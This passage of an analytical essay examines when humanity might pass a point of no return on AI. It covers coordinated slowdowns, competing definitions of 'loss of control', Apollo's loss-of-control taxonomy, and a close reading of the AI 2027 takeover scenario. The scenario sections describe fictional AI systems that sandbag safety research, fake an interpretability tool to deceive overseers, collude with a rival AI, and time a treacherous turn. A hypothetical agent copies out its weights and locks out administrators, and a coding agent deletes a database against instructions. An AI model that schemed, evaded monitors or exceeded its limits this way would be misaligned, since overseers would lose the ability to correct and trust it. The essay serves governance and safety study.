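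Kokotajlo and his co-authors want to raise q by letting rivals see what the others are doing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their essay recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Companies would be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

Stopping can also be partial. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe AI applications. This weakens the case for an early soft point of no return, because people who rely on today's systems have a strong reason to keep them but a weaker reason to insist on more powerful ones.

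The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* is more pessimistic about halting AI's advance, arguing that the world may have lost the power to do so, but it maintains that the world can still govern AI. If both judgments are right, the point of no return may have passed for halting AI's advance but not for governing AI.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

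Some readers of Alfour's essay thought the soft point might already have passed, and one brought up GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its eagerness to please. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Many paying customers had become attached to it, and according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. OpenAI could turn the model off, but restored it because people liked it.

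The reversal didn't last. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work elsewhere. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time the company retired the model anyway. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

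OpenAI's reluctance to turn off GPT-4o, a popular model, disappeared in about six months. But the company had newer models that it considered good enough to replace GPT-4o, so its customers gave up one of its systems for another. GPT-4o also wasn't fully turned off. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the retired models would stay available through the API, the interface that lets other software use them. Withdrawing a popular system with nothing to replace it would be a better test of the soft point.

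The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was a harder test. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, and it did so the same day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Fable 5 had been on general release for less than a week. Officials had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

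Anthropic later said that the government acted because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, which let them find software flaws that an attacker might exploit. By July 1 the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable was widely available again, but Mythos returned only for a group of American organizations that the government had approved (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to limit the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request.

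Few lawyers would have expected this. Four days before the order, an analysis in Just Security argued that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a statute. The administration used export controls instead, although an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes export law as a strained fit. In August, officials reportedly completed a framework for reviewing new models but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". It was still secret in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, pointed out that the public didn't know which models it covered.

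The withdrawal is good evidence against the claim that AI companies have captured the US government so completely that it can't act against them. The government forced a leading company's newest product off the market within hours, over the company's objections. The withdrawal is weaker evidence that the government would stop a system that millions of people relied on. Almost nobody could have come to depend on Fable in a few days, the ban lasted less than three weeks, and officials were worried about hackers rather than a takeover. According to Anthropic, the order concerned access to two finished models and didn't require the company to stop building their successors.

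Transformer couldn't tell whether the administration issued the order out of concern for safety or to crush a company it disliked. Either way, the government showed that it had the power to act against a company. But if the motive was dislike, nobody can count on the government to use that power against a company it favors.

People inside the AI industry also pressed for a slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would let the government block risky training runs and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes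 a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". So far these are only requests, though the people making them would bear some of the burden of a slowdown.

The midterm elections that month tested whether the industry's money could keep opponents out of office. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis published after the vote, found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well. AI didn't seem to decide many races, and a strong law would still need the president's signature. The result is what one would expect if the will to act had been temporarily weak, though a better test will be whether the new Congress passes anything the companies oppose.

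### Whether the belief can make itself true

Some people who build AI think it is already too late to stop. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects AI to rule over people permanently once superintelligence arrives, "which we cannot stop at this point", though he said he didn't prefer that outcome. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found such thinking not unusual there. This is one person's impression, and the signatures on the July letter suggest that many people in the industry disagree.

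Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has expressed a similar sense of inevitability in a more cheerful tone. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes him as saying, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return.)

The employee probably meant that the companies and governments involved will never agree to stop, a belief that can be self-fulfilling. In the first version of the model with five developers, each one continues because it sees only a 30% chance that the others will stop. Each then sees the others continue and concludes that its pessimism was right. If they had all started at 50%, they would all have stopped, and their optimism would have seemed equally justified. If the employee instead meant that AI systems can already resist a shutdown, believing it wouldn't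 make it true, and two of the most advanced models went offline within hours in June.

In the version with a prize of 12 and no penalty, the developers carry on regardless of what they expect. Fatalism can still do harm there, because officials who hear from the people building AI that nobody can stop it have less reason to set up the inspections and penalties that would change the developers' choice.

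eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports a worry that dramatic timelines such as *AI 2027* could foster fatalism, although *AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which governments intervene and humanity survives.

The resigned employee isn't necessarily irrational. A developer that is right to put the chance at 30% would gain nothing by stopping alone, and more hope wouldn't change the odds. It needs evidence about the others, such as a public commitment that would be expensive to break, or inspectors who can confirm that a rival has paused its training. If that evidence raises all five developers' estimates from 30% to 50%, they stop, even though none of them has gained a new power or changed what it wants.

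## Deciding how permanent a loss of control must be

If people can still regain control of an AI system after it escapes, an order to shut it down may come in time. Official definitions differ on whether such an escape counts as a "loss of control", because only some require the loss to be lasting.

### What the official definitions require

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, defined loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". More than 100 independent experts contribute to the report, including an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations.

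The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control in two ways. The executive summary keeps the old wording, which concerns whether people know how to regain control, while the chapter on loss of control says that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". If everyone knew that cutting off a country's electricity for a month would stop a system, only the chapter's wording would cover the case, because the shutdown would be ruinous. If nobody knew how to stop a system until an engineer found an easy fix after a week, only the summary's wording would cover that week.

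The chapter also covers only active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It leaves passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer control important decisions, to a section on human autonomy. A policymaker who read only the chapter would miss most of what gradual disempowerment involves.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The text in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* uses "loss of control" for the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, whether or not they could later regain control. An appendix lists being difficult or impossible to reverse, along with speed and reach, among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, but a risk can be systemic without being hard to reverse.

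*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior as a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), applies when the operator can't prevent unwanted outcomes or "revert the system to a previous safe state". This definition falls between the EU's and the Safety Report's because it mentions recovery, but only by the operator. A government might be able to stop a system that its operator can't.

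### An escape that lasts eleven days

A hypothetical incident shows how much the wording matters. A developer's AI agent that schedules ships for several large ports copies its weights to rented servers in three countries and locks the human administrators out of the scheduling system. Engineers know at once that they need to get the three data centers to cut the power, then rebuild the software from backups. The work takes 11 days, and the delays cost $6 billion.

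Under the EU's definition, this is a loss of control, because for 11 days the developer can't direct the model or shut it down. Under the Safety Report's older wording it isn't, because there is a clear path to regaining control from the first morning. Under the newer wording, the answer depends on whether $6 billion is "extremely costly", and the chapter gives no threshold.

The EU's choice makes sense for a reporting rule. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) normally requires a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. In the port incident, the five-day deadline passes while the agent is still running. A developer that waited to find out whether it could regain control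 would report too late to get much help.

Even on day 12, the developer might be wrong to think it had regained control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices. If the authorities reconnect everything before removing those copies, the incident can start again.

Gruetzemacher adopts the Safety Report's newer wording but treats its two cases separately, recommending response plans for losses that are extremely costly to reverse and resilience for those that are impossible to reverse. Resilience here means preparations that keep recovery possible, such as machines that obey only cryptographically authorized commands and physical controls that let people quickly shut down power plants. In the port incident, the backups keep recovery possible. Without them or any other way to run the ports, the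 same agent might have caused a far longer loss. Permanence therefore depends on what people have prepared as well as on what the AI system can do.

Gruetzemacher classifies gradual disempowerment as extremely costly rather than impossible to reverse. He includes a case in which people can't collectively decide to turn the systems off. Calling that case reversible seems optimistic, because a recovery plan is of little use if no one can order it carried out.

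### Apollo's three degrees of loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tried to replace the yes-or-no question with degrees. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. They kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage.

They rated each scenario on two scales. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. They then sorted events into three groups:

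- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. An example is the AI coding tool that deleted a company's database against instructions.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

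Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at $1.4 billion in damage. That figure is an inflation-adjusted version of the threshold in a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. They found no published figure for the upper line, existential catastrophe, and drew it for illustration.

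Both scales run from 0 to 100 and use the same formula:

score = 100 × log(damage in dollars) / log(550 trillion).

Damage of $1 scores 0, $1.4 billion scores 62 and $550 trillion scores 100. The port incident would score 66, which makes it a bounded loss, though it would do less damage than any of the 12 published scenarios, the smallest of which costs $30 billion. Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in damage adds just under 7 points, so an event that scores 90 does about 30 times as much damage as one that scores 80.

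The larger difficulty is that Stix and colleagues used one estimate of economic damage for both persistence and severity. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both scales, and the graph can't show whether the two ever differ. They call damage an imperfect proxy and invite better methods. But the cases where persistence and severity differ matter most for a point of no return. A very capable system that escaped and did nothing harmful for a year would score close to zero, although people might already be unable to stop it.

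A prosperous form of disempowerment would be just as hard to classify. In a rich country, AI systems might run the ministries, the courts and most companies. Officials could switch off any one model, but its replacement would do the same work in the same way, and nobody would remember how to govern without AI. Elections would change nothing, and the economy would be growing, so there would be no damage to enter into the formula. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out because it is too uncertain for their method. Their strict category could include a permanent loss of control that people survive, but none of the 12 scenarios describes one.

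The selection of scenarios also affects the conclusions, because people who write scenarios usually choose dramatic ones and the filter removed those that nobody could price. This weakens Stix and colleagues' inference that small incidents don't belong under "loss of control", which they base on none of the 12 scenarios falling below $1.4 billion. Their legal argument is stronger. The EU code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the European market, and deleting a database doesn't have that kind of impact.

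### Vulnerable, but not yet harmed

The same work describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire by themselves, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues think that economic and strategic pressure will probably bring society into this state, and that a trigger will then very likely occur eventually. Solving alignment wouldn't be enough, since malfunctions would still occur. They therefore recommend working indefinitely to keep that state from turning into a loss of control, through testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do and emergency plans.

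Either the start of this state or the trigger might seem to be the point of no return. A small calculation suggests that it is often neither. Suppose that a society in this state has a 5% chance of a trigger each year, and that a trigger always leads to a permanent loss. The society can leave the state by withdrawing the systems' access, which takes two years. If it starts now, its chance of avoiding a loss is

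0.95² = 90%.

Now suppose that dependence on the systems grows until withdrawing access is no longer possible. The chance of getting through the next 20 years is then

0.95²⁰ = 36%.

If the society requires a 50% chance, it passes the point of no return when it loses the ability to withdraw. By then it may have been vulnerable for years, and the trigger may still be decades away. The start of the vulnerable state is too early a date because the society can still withdraw, and the trigger is too late a date unless withdrawal remains possible until then.

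Better safeguards could change the answer. If they cut the annual chance of a trigger to 1%, even a society with no way out would have an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one. Over 100 years the chance is only 37%, so a society that relies on suspension has to keep improving its safeguards or eventually find a way to withdraw.

### Control over outcomes instead of machines

All of these definitions are about whether people control AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* focuses instead on whether people can get what they want. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for instance, because it happens whatever anyone does.

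Control in this sense has four requirements, which apply to a person, a company or humanity as a whole:

1. People can set goals and change them.
2. They have a working control loop, meaning that they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls requisite variety.
4. The parts of their system pursue goals that fit the overall goal.

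On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. In one of the paper's examples, fake evidence made by AI floods a court. The judges lose some ability to reach sound verdicts, but no AI system takes over the court. People could also keep control of their food supply without directly controlling the AI systems that help to run it.

The four requirements also help determine whether control can be recovered. Losing control at one level does not necessarily mean losing it at higher levels. In the port incident, the developer loses control of its agent, but control returns because the governments involved can still sense the problem, decide and act. The paper's clearest case of a loss without recovery is a truck driver who dies in a crash, because nobody is left to set the goal. These cases suggest that a loss is recoverable if someone can still choose a different goal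 and has, or can rebuild, the means to pursue it. In the prosperous country, people can still wish for a different government, but they have lost the knowledge to run one, so recovery depends on whether they can relearn it.

In the paper's notation, this is close to the earlier definition of the point of no return. Someone is in control of a goal g if a system s is available for which f(g, s) = yes, meaning that s can reliably achieve g. A system is any means of reaching a goal, so it corresponds to the plan in the earlier definition, and "reliably" corresponds to the required chance of success. The point of no return for a goal is then the last time at which such a system is available.

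One weakness of this definition is that people can appear to be in control because they have stopped wanting much. A prisoner who wants only to read the books in the cell can set that goal and achieve it every day. The residents of the prosperous country might likewise adjust their goals to whatever the AI systems allow. Anyone who uses the definition to detect disempowerment should choose a list of important goals beforehand, such as replacing a government or banning a technology, and check whether people could still achieve them if they tried.

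The definition is also far too broad to mark a point of no return by itself. According to the paper, loss of control in this sense has long been possible, well before superintelligence.

### The two-part test

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets the strictest standard for people who survive. It defines them as permanently disempowered if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People can have influence in this sense without supervising every action.

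The two parts need different evidence. Researchers can investigate the first by looking at who makes decisions now and whether anyone can overturn those decisions. The second concerns the future, and waiting can't settle it. The paper points out that a collapsed civilization's failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Someone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what will keep preventing recovery.

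Either part can fail first. After a coup, people may have no influence but still have the skills and organizations to win it back. In another society, people may still have influence but have let those skills and organizations decay so much that they couldn't recover from losing it. The second society passes the test for now, and nothing would look wrong, but it should treat any loss of influence as potentially final.

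### What could make a loss last

Political losses of control have often been reversed, though not always quickly. Anyone who claims that AI could make such a loss permanent therefore has to explain why the usual causes of change would stop working. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave the most detailed explanation in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

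Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Digital minds needn't age, and an institution could restore a damaged one from a stored copy. Goals also drift as people reinterpret them, but an institution could keep several copies of its goals and compare them. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of corruption, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are corrupted is

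3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%.

More copies would reduce it further. Finally, rivals and rebels can overthrow governments, but an institution with a monopoly on force would face neither as long as its AI soldiers and police stayed loyal.

All three are probably necessary. An ageless ruler can still lose a war, and a government that nobody can overthrow may change its mind and give power back. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, adds that new technology has constantly caused upheaval, and that this could stop once there is little left to invent.

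These arguments concern what is feasible and don't forecast what will happen. An AI system trying to keep power would have to meet the four requirements of control, including the last, that its copies and successors share its goals. Comparing stored copies protects against random errors but not against a mistake that all of them contain. The same tools could protect a constitution that keeps people in charge, so lock-in isn't always a loss for humanity.

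Lock-in matters because permanence depends on how the chance of recovery changes over time. A disempowered population with a steady 1% chance of recovery each year has a 63% chance of recovering within a century and is almost certain to recover within 500 years. If the chance instead starts at 10% in the first year but halves every year after that, as the new rulers remove one weakness after another, the probability that the population never recovers is 81%. Most of its chance of recovery falls in the first few years.

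### Matching the standard to the use

The port incident and the prosperous country get quite different treatment.

| Standard | The ports | The prosperous country |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control | Probably not, since officials can switch off any one model |
| Safety Report, summary wording | No, the path back was clear | Arguable, as a passive loss |
| Safety Report, chapter wording | Depends on what counts as extremely costly | Outside the chapter's focus |
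| Apollo taxonomy | Bounded loss | Out of scope |
| Control as setting and achieving goals | Lost by the developer, kept by governments | Lost for major political goals |
| Two-part test | No | Yes, if people have no realistic way to relearn how to govern |

Incident reporting needs a standard that doesn't require permanence, like the EU's, because nobody can judge in the first five days whether a loss of control is permanent. The Safety Report's newer wording is better for emergency planners, who need to consider how difficult recovery would be and who would bear the burden. The definition based on goals suits long-term monitoring because it can be used to identify a decline even while every individual model still follows instructions.

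Defining a point of no return calls for the two-part test and an explanation of what would make the loss last. Under a weaker standard, the point would already have passed, because people have lost control of AI systems in minor ways and recovered. But the test shouldn't require certainty that the loss is permanent. The chance V, defined earlier, covers every plan that could still avoid the outcome, including plans to regain control if the outcome is a permanent loss. If people who have lost control have a 60% chance of regaining it, they are past the point of no return under a required chance of 80%, but not under one of 50%.

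## Finding the point in a sudden takeover scenario

Most descriptions of an AI takeover leave out who did what and when, so nobody can search them for a point of no return. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) supplies those details. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the world in AI, from 2025 until AI systems kill humanity in 2030. In a second ending, which branches off in October 2027, people survive.

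This is a scenario, so its months shouldn't be taken literally, and the order of events matters more here than the dates. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, co-author Eli Lifland explains that the team tried to get the main points right and then had to invent details, each of them unlikely. He thinks the specific goals they gave the AI had maybe a 10% or 20% chance of being right. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. They have since revised their forecasts in both directions (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

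### From weak checks to the killing

In April 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. Early in training, it sometimes makes up data. It later does this less often, but the company can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check one day of its work. Managers expect the doubters to prove their case. In May, a defense contract brings in security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they might talk to the press.

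By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so each copy does about a year's thinking every week. Most of Agent-4's training rewarded success at difficult tasks and only a small part rewarded honesty, so it has come to value success and treats the company's rules as an annoyance. Its next job is to design a successor, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

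The checks on Agent-4 are thin. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that monitoring gets 1% of the computing power. If the monitoring model costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, it can cover

1% / 10% = 10%

of Agent-4's computation. The company catches it all the same. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when researchers add random noise to them, which suggests that they had been using part of their ability to do it badly. Probes that give a rough idea of what the model is thinking about keep picking up deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. None of this is proof. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

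In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and government officials join the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with some quick retraining that makes the warning signs go away.

Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November. Agent-5 controls the evidence that reaches the committee. For instance, it builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but always declares Agent-5 harmless. By December, generals, cabinet officials and leading members of Congress talk to it for hours a day. In 2028 it enters the armed forces and the wider economy, and by the end of the year the special zones it manages are producing a million robots a month. It also secretly reaches an understanding with DeepCent's system, which is misaligned too. In 2029, the United States and China agree to replace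 both systems with Consensus-1, which they design together but which secretly serves the old systems' goals. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its factories and kills them with biological weapons and drones.

### Who could still have stopped it

One commentator puts the point of no return at the October vote, when the committee clears Agent-4. If two members had changed sides, the committee would have voted 6–4 to slow down. This date is probably right for the safety team, which could only stop Agent-4 by persuading the committee. After the vote, an increasingly capable adversary works against any new evidence the team might find.

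After the vote, the committee could still meet again in November and reverse its decision. Even in December, Agent-5 decides against an open coup because people could probably still "pull the plug". But the committee would have no new reason to act, since the system it would have to investigate now produces the results of the investigation. Waiting for new evidence therefore makes the committee too late once Agent-5 controls the evidence in November, although it could act on its old suspicions until about the end of the year.

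Also in November, China's leader offers the United States unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. He fears that the United States will use its AI to overthrow his government, and his own scientists have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most Americans favor talks, but the president refuses because his side is winning. In October, the main argument against slowing down had been that China would take the lead. A treaty would have removed that argument, so the chance of avoiding a takeover may briefly have been higher in November than on the day of the vote.

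The point could also have come before September. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4. In that case there would have been no memo or vote, and the same commentator would place the point at the decisions that let a misaligned system go unnoticed, such as spending too little on checks.

The scenario doesn't give odds for these steps, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that the checks have a 50% chance of catching Agent-4, that a committee shown the evidence would slow down half the time, and that a slowdown would work 60% of the time. Suppose also that there is no other way to avoid a takeover. In August, the safety team's chance is

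0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15%.

Better checks that caught Agent-4 90% of the time would raise the safety team's chance to only 27%. In October, the committee has the evidence and controls the vote, so its chance is 60%. If a 50% chance is enough, the safety team could never have reached it alone, but the committee still can then.

Kokotajlo and colleagues choose a later date than the vote. They call December 2027 probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, and Lifland likewise told AXRP that the point came in late 2027 or at the end of the year. Someone who counts only physical force might choose a date in 2028, because people still have nuclear weapons and stronger armies when the year begins. By 2029, everyone knows that the AI systems would win a fight. But to use that force in 2028, commanders who rely on Agent-5 for advice would have to plan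 an attack on its data centers without its finding out, and DeepCent's system would be on Agent-5's side.

| Candidate | Who could act | What they could still do | Reason for or against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks, April to August 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders | Pay for better checks or delay Agent-4 | Right if nobody would have caught Agent-4, but the safety team did |
| The vote, October 2027 | Safety team | Win over two committee members | The team has no other route, but the committee can vote again |
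| The refused treaty, November 2027 | US president | Accept the pause and stop Agent-5 | China wants to stop too, but neither side trusts the other to comply |
| End of human control, December 2027 | Officials who control the data centers | Cut the power | It would probably work, but Agent-5 makes sure they see no reason to |
| Loss of superior force, 2028 | Armed forces | Destroy data centers and factories | People are still stronger at first, but Agent-5 advises their commanders |
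| The killing, mid-2030 | Nobody | Nothing | It is the first openly hostile act, but all the means of preventing it have gone |

December 2027 is the most defensible date for the point of no return if the group is the US government and the outcome is a takeover. Until then, a few officials could act on suspicions they already have, using a method that would probably work. Afterwards, they would need to outwit a superintelligence they consult every day.

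### An escape with another deadline

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, brings in dozens of outside researchers, and questions isolated older copies about their work. The copies' contradictions expose enough lies for the company to shut Agent-4 down.

A reader might object that a system as capable as Agent-4 would have talked the committee out of slowing down. Perhaps Agent-4 was much better at AI research than at politics, or the committee locked the memory before Agent-4 knew of the decision. A reader who finds both explanations weak has reason to put the point of no return before October.

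OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which is still misaligned but has to reason in plain English, so people can see any plotting. Experiments on it lead to Safer-2, which is aligned and which people can still read. Safer-3 is too complex for people to read, but Safer-2 can check it. In April 2028 it produces Safer-4, a superintelligence. By then, AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the case for Safer-4's safety. The alignment team knows that it has "just one shot", because if Safer-4 is misaligned, nobody will find out until it is too late.

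In the story, Safer-4 is aligned. If Safer-3 had been secretly misaligned and had built Safer-4 to serve its own goals, that spring would have looked the same to everyone at the company. The point of no return would then have come about six months after the vote that seemed to have prevented it.

There are more handovers after Safer-4, since each system is supposed to help align the next. If every handover has an independent 95% chance of success, five in a row succeed with probability

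0.95⁵ = 77%,

and ten in a row with probability 60%. A real chain might do better, because an aligned superintelligence could be very good at aligning its successor. It might also do worse, because an early mistake could spoil all the later checks.

Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a safer version that would still end well if solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, and say it makes optimistic technical assumptions.

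In this ending, China's leaders reach their own point of no return. In June 2028, American diplomats warn them that their system, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned. The leaders refuse to let the Americans inspect it but agree to run some tests designed by Safer-4. DeepCent-2 passes the tests, possibly because it sabotaged them. In 2030 it helps overthrow the government.

The American public avoids an AI takeover but could still lose its influence to the 10 to 20 people on the Oversight Committee, who command the superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the members would most likely have decided in 2028, after fighting among themselves, whether to give up that power. Voters might not have learned the result until years later.

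### Why the decisive moment stays hidden

In the race ending, two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the killing. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how such a gap could arise. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI that understands its position cooperates while it is weak, and does so more convincingly as it becomes more capable. Once it is strong enough to win, it attacks without warning.

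People can pass the point of no return before any AI system has a decisive advantage. In December 2027, Agent-5 might still lose an open fight. It gains its advantage over the next two years from factories and weapons that people build on its advice. The point of no return comes earlier because, by December 2027, nobody is likely to interrupt this process.

A closer race between companies could change that. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that with three equally capable companies, each one's AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland thought the government might still pick a favorite, and that even a two-month lead could become very large when AI is improving so fast. But he agreed that power would be less concentrated, and said people could probably use the other companies' systems to watch for a rogue one.

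Agent-4 stays inside the company that developed it, whereas many older takeover stories begin with an AI system escaping, which would at least be a visible event. Lifland reasons that the leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the systems inside, and people who noticed it would unite against it. By staying, the system can first win over the company and then, through the company, the government. Escape makes more sense for a system that can't make its successor loyal, since it would lose its position even if it stayed.

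Waiting makes sense for similar reasons. Suppose that a coup in December 2027 has a 70% chance of success, and that a coup in mid-2030 is certain to succeed if nobody has discovered the plan. If the chance of discovery is 1% a year, a system that waits succeeds with probability

0.99²·⁵ = 97.5%.

Attacking early is better for the AI only if its chance of being discovered is above about 13% a year. Good detection helps people even if it provokes an early attack, because an early attack has a 30% chance of failing, compared with 2.5% for a later one.

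There is little justification for the exact length of the gap in *AI 2027*. Lifland conceded that the AI's state of mind is "a bit of a weird combination", since it is sure people won't take back control but not yet sure it can survive without them. He said the team hadn't thought much about the timing. A six-month gap would fit the rest of the story almost as well.

A long quiet period also misleads people about the risk. Suppose they start by giving a 50% chance that a system is misaligned, and they expect a misaligned system to have a 5% chance of betraying itself each week. The chance that it would stay quiet for a year is

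0.95⁵² = 7%.

An aligned system would certainly stay quiet, so after a quiet year they put the chance of misalignment at

0.07 / (1 + 0.07) = 6.5%.

If a misaligned system would never reveal itself before it could win, the quiet year is no evidence of alignment, and the probability that the system is misaligned should still be 50%. In the scenario, though, public trust grows with every week that passes without treachery.

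*AI 2027* is more hopeful than Bostrom's account in one respect, because Agent-4 starts scheming before it is good at hiding it and so leaves evidence in September, while people can still shut it down. This period is the best time to catch it, but it lasts only about two months, until Agent-5 takes control of the evidence.

### Self-sufficient AI as a late marker

An AI system that killed everyone would need to be able to keep running without people. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone to forecast. She means a population of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

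AI systems would need far more than intelligence to keep running without people. Robots would have to maintain the power plants, chips and buildings. For the AI population to grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build more power plants. Eventually the systems would need substitutes for scarce materials and protection from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Reaching this milestone also depends on what people have handed over. An AI that could run a power plant but has never had the robots to do so might not manage it in time if everyone died.

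AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop working, so an AI that aimed to survive would need to become self-sufficient first. A system might still kill everyone before then if it didn't aim to survive or if it overestimated what its robots could do.

An AI system doesn't need to be self-sufficient to take control, since once in control it can get people to do the physical work. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does this in 2028, when it directs construction workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. The robot economy in that scenario becomes self-sufficient only after the point of no return, perhaps as much as two years later. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep secure control of the world while still depending on people, and warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place.

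A self-sufficient AI might still leave people alive. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50%, although he said many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take very little of such a system's resources, and it might care about them slightly. On his estimate, a group that required only a 50% chance of avoiding extinction would not have passed its point of no return in December 2027, even though it had lost control and could no longer improve that chance.

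### Ten years or fifty

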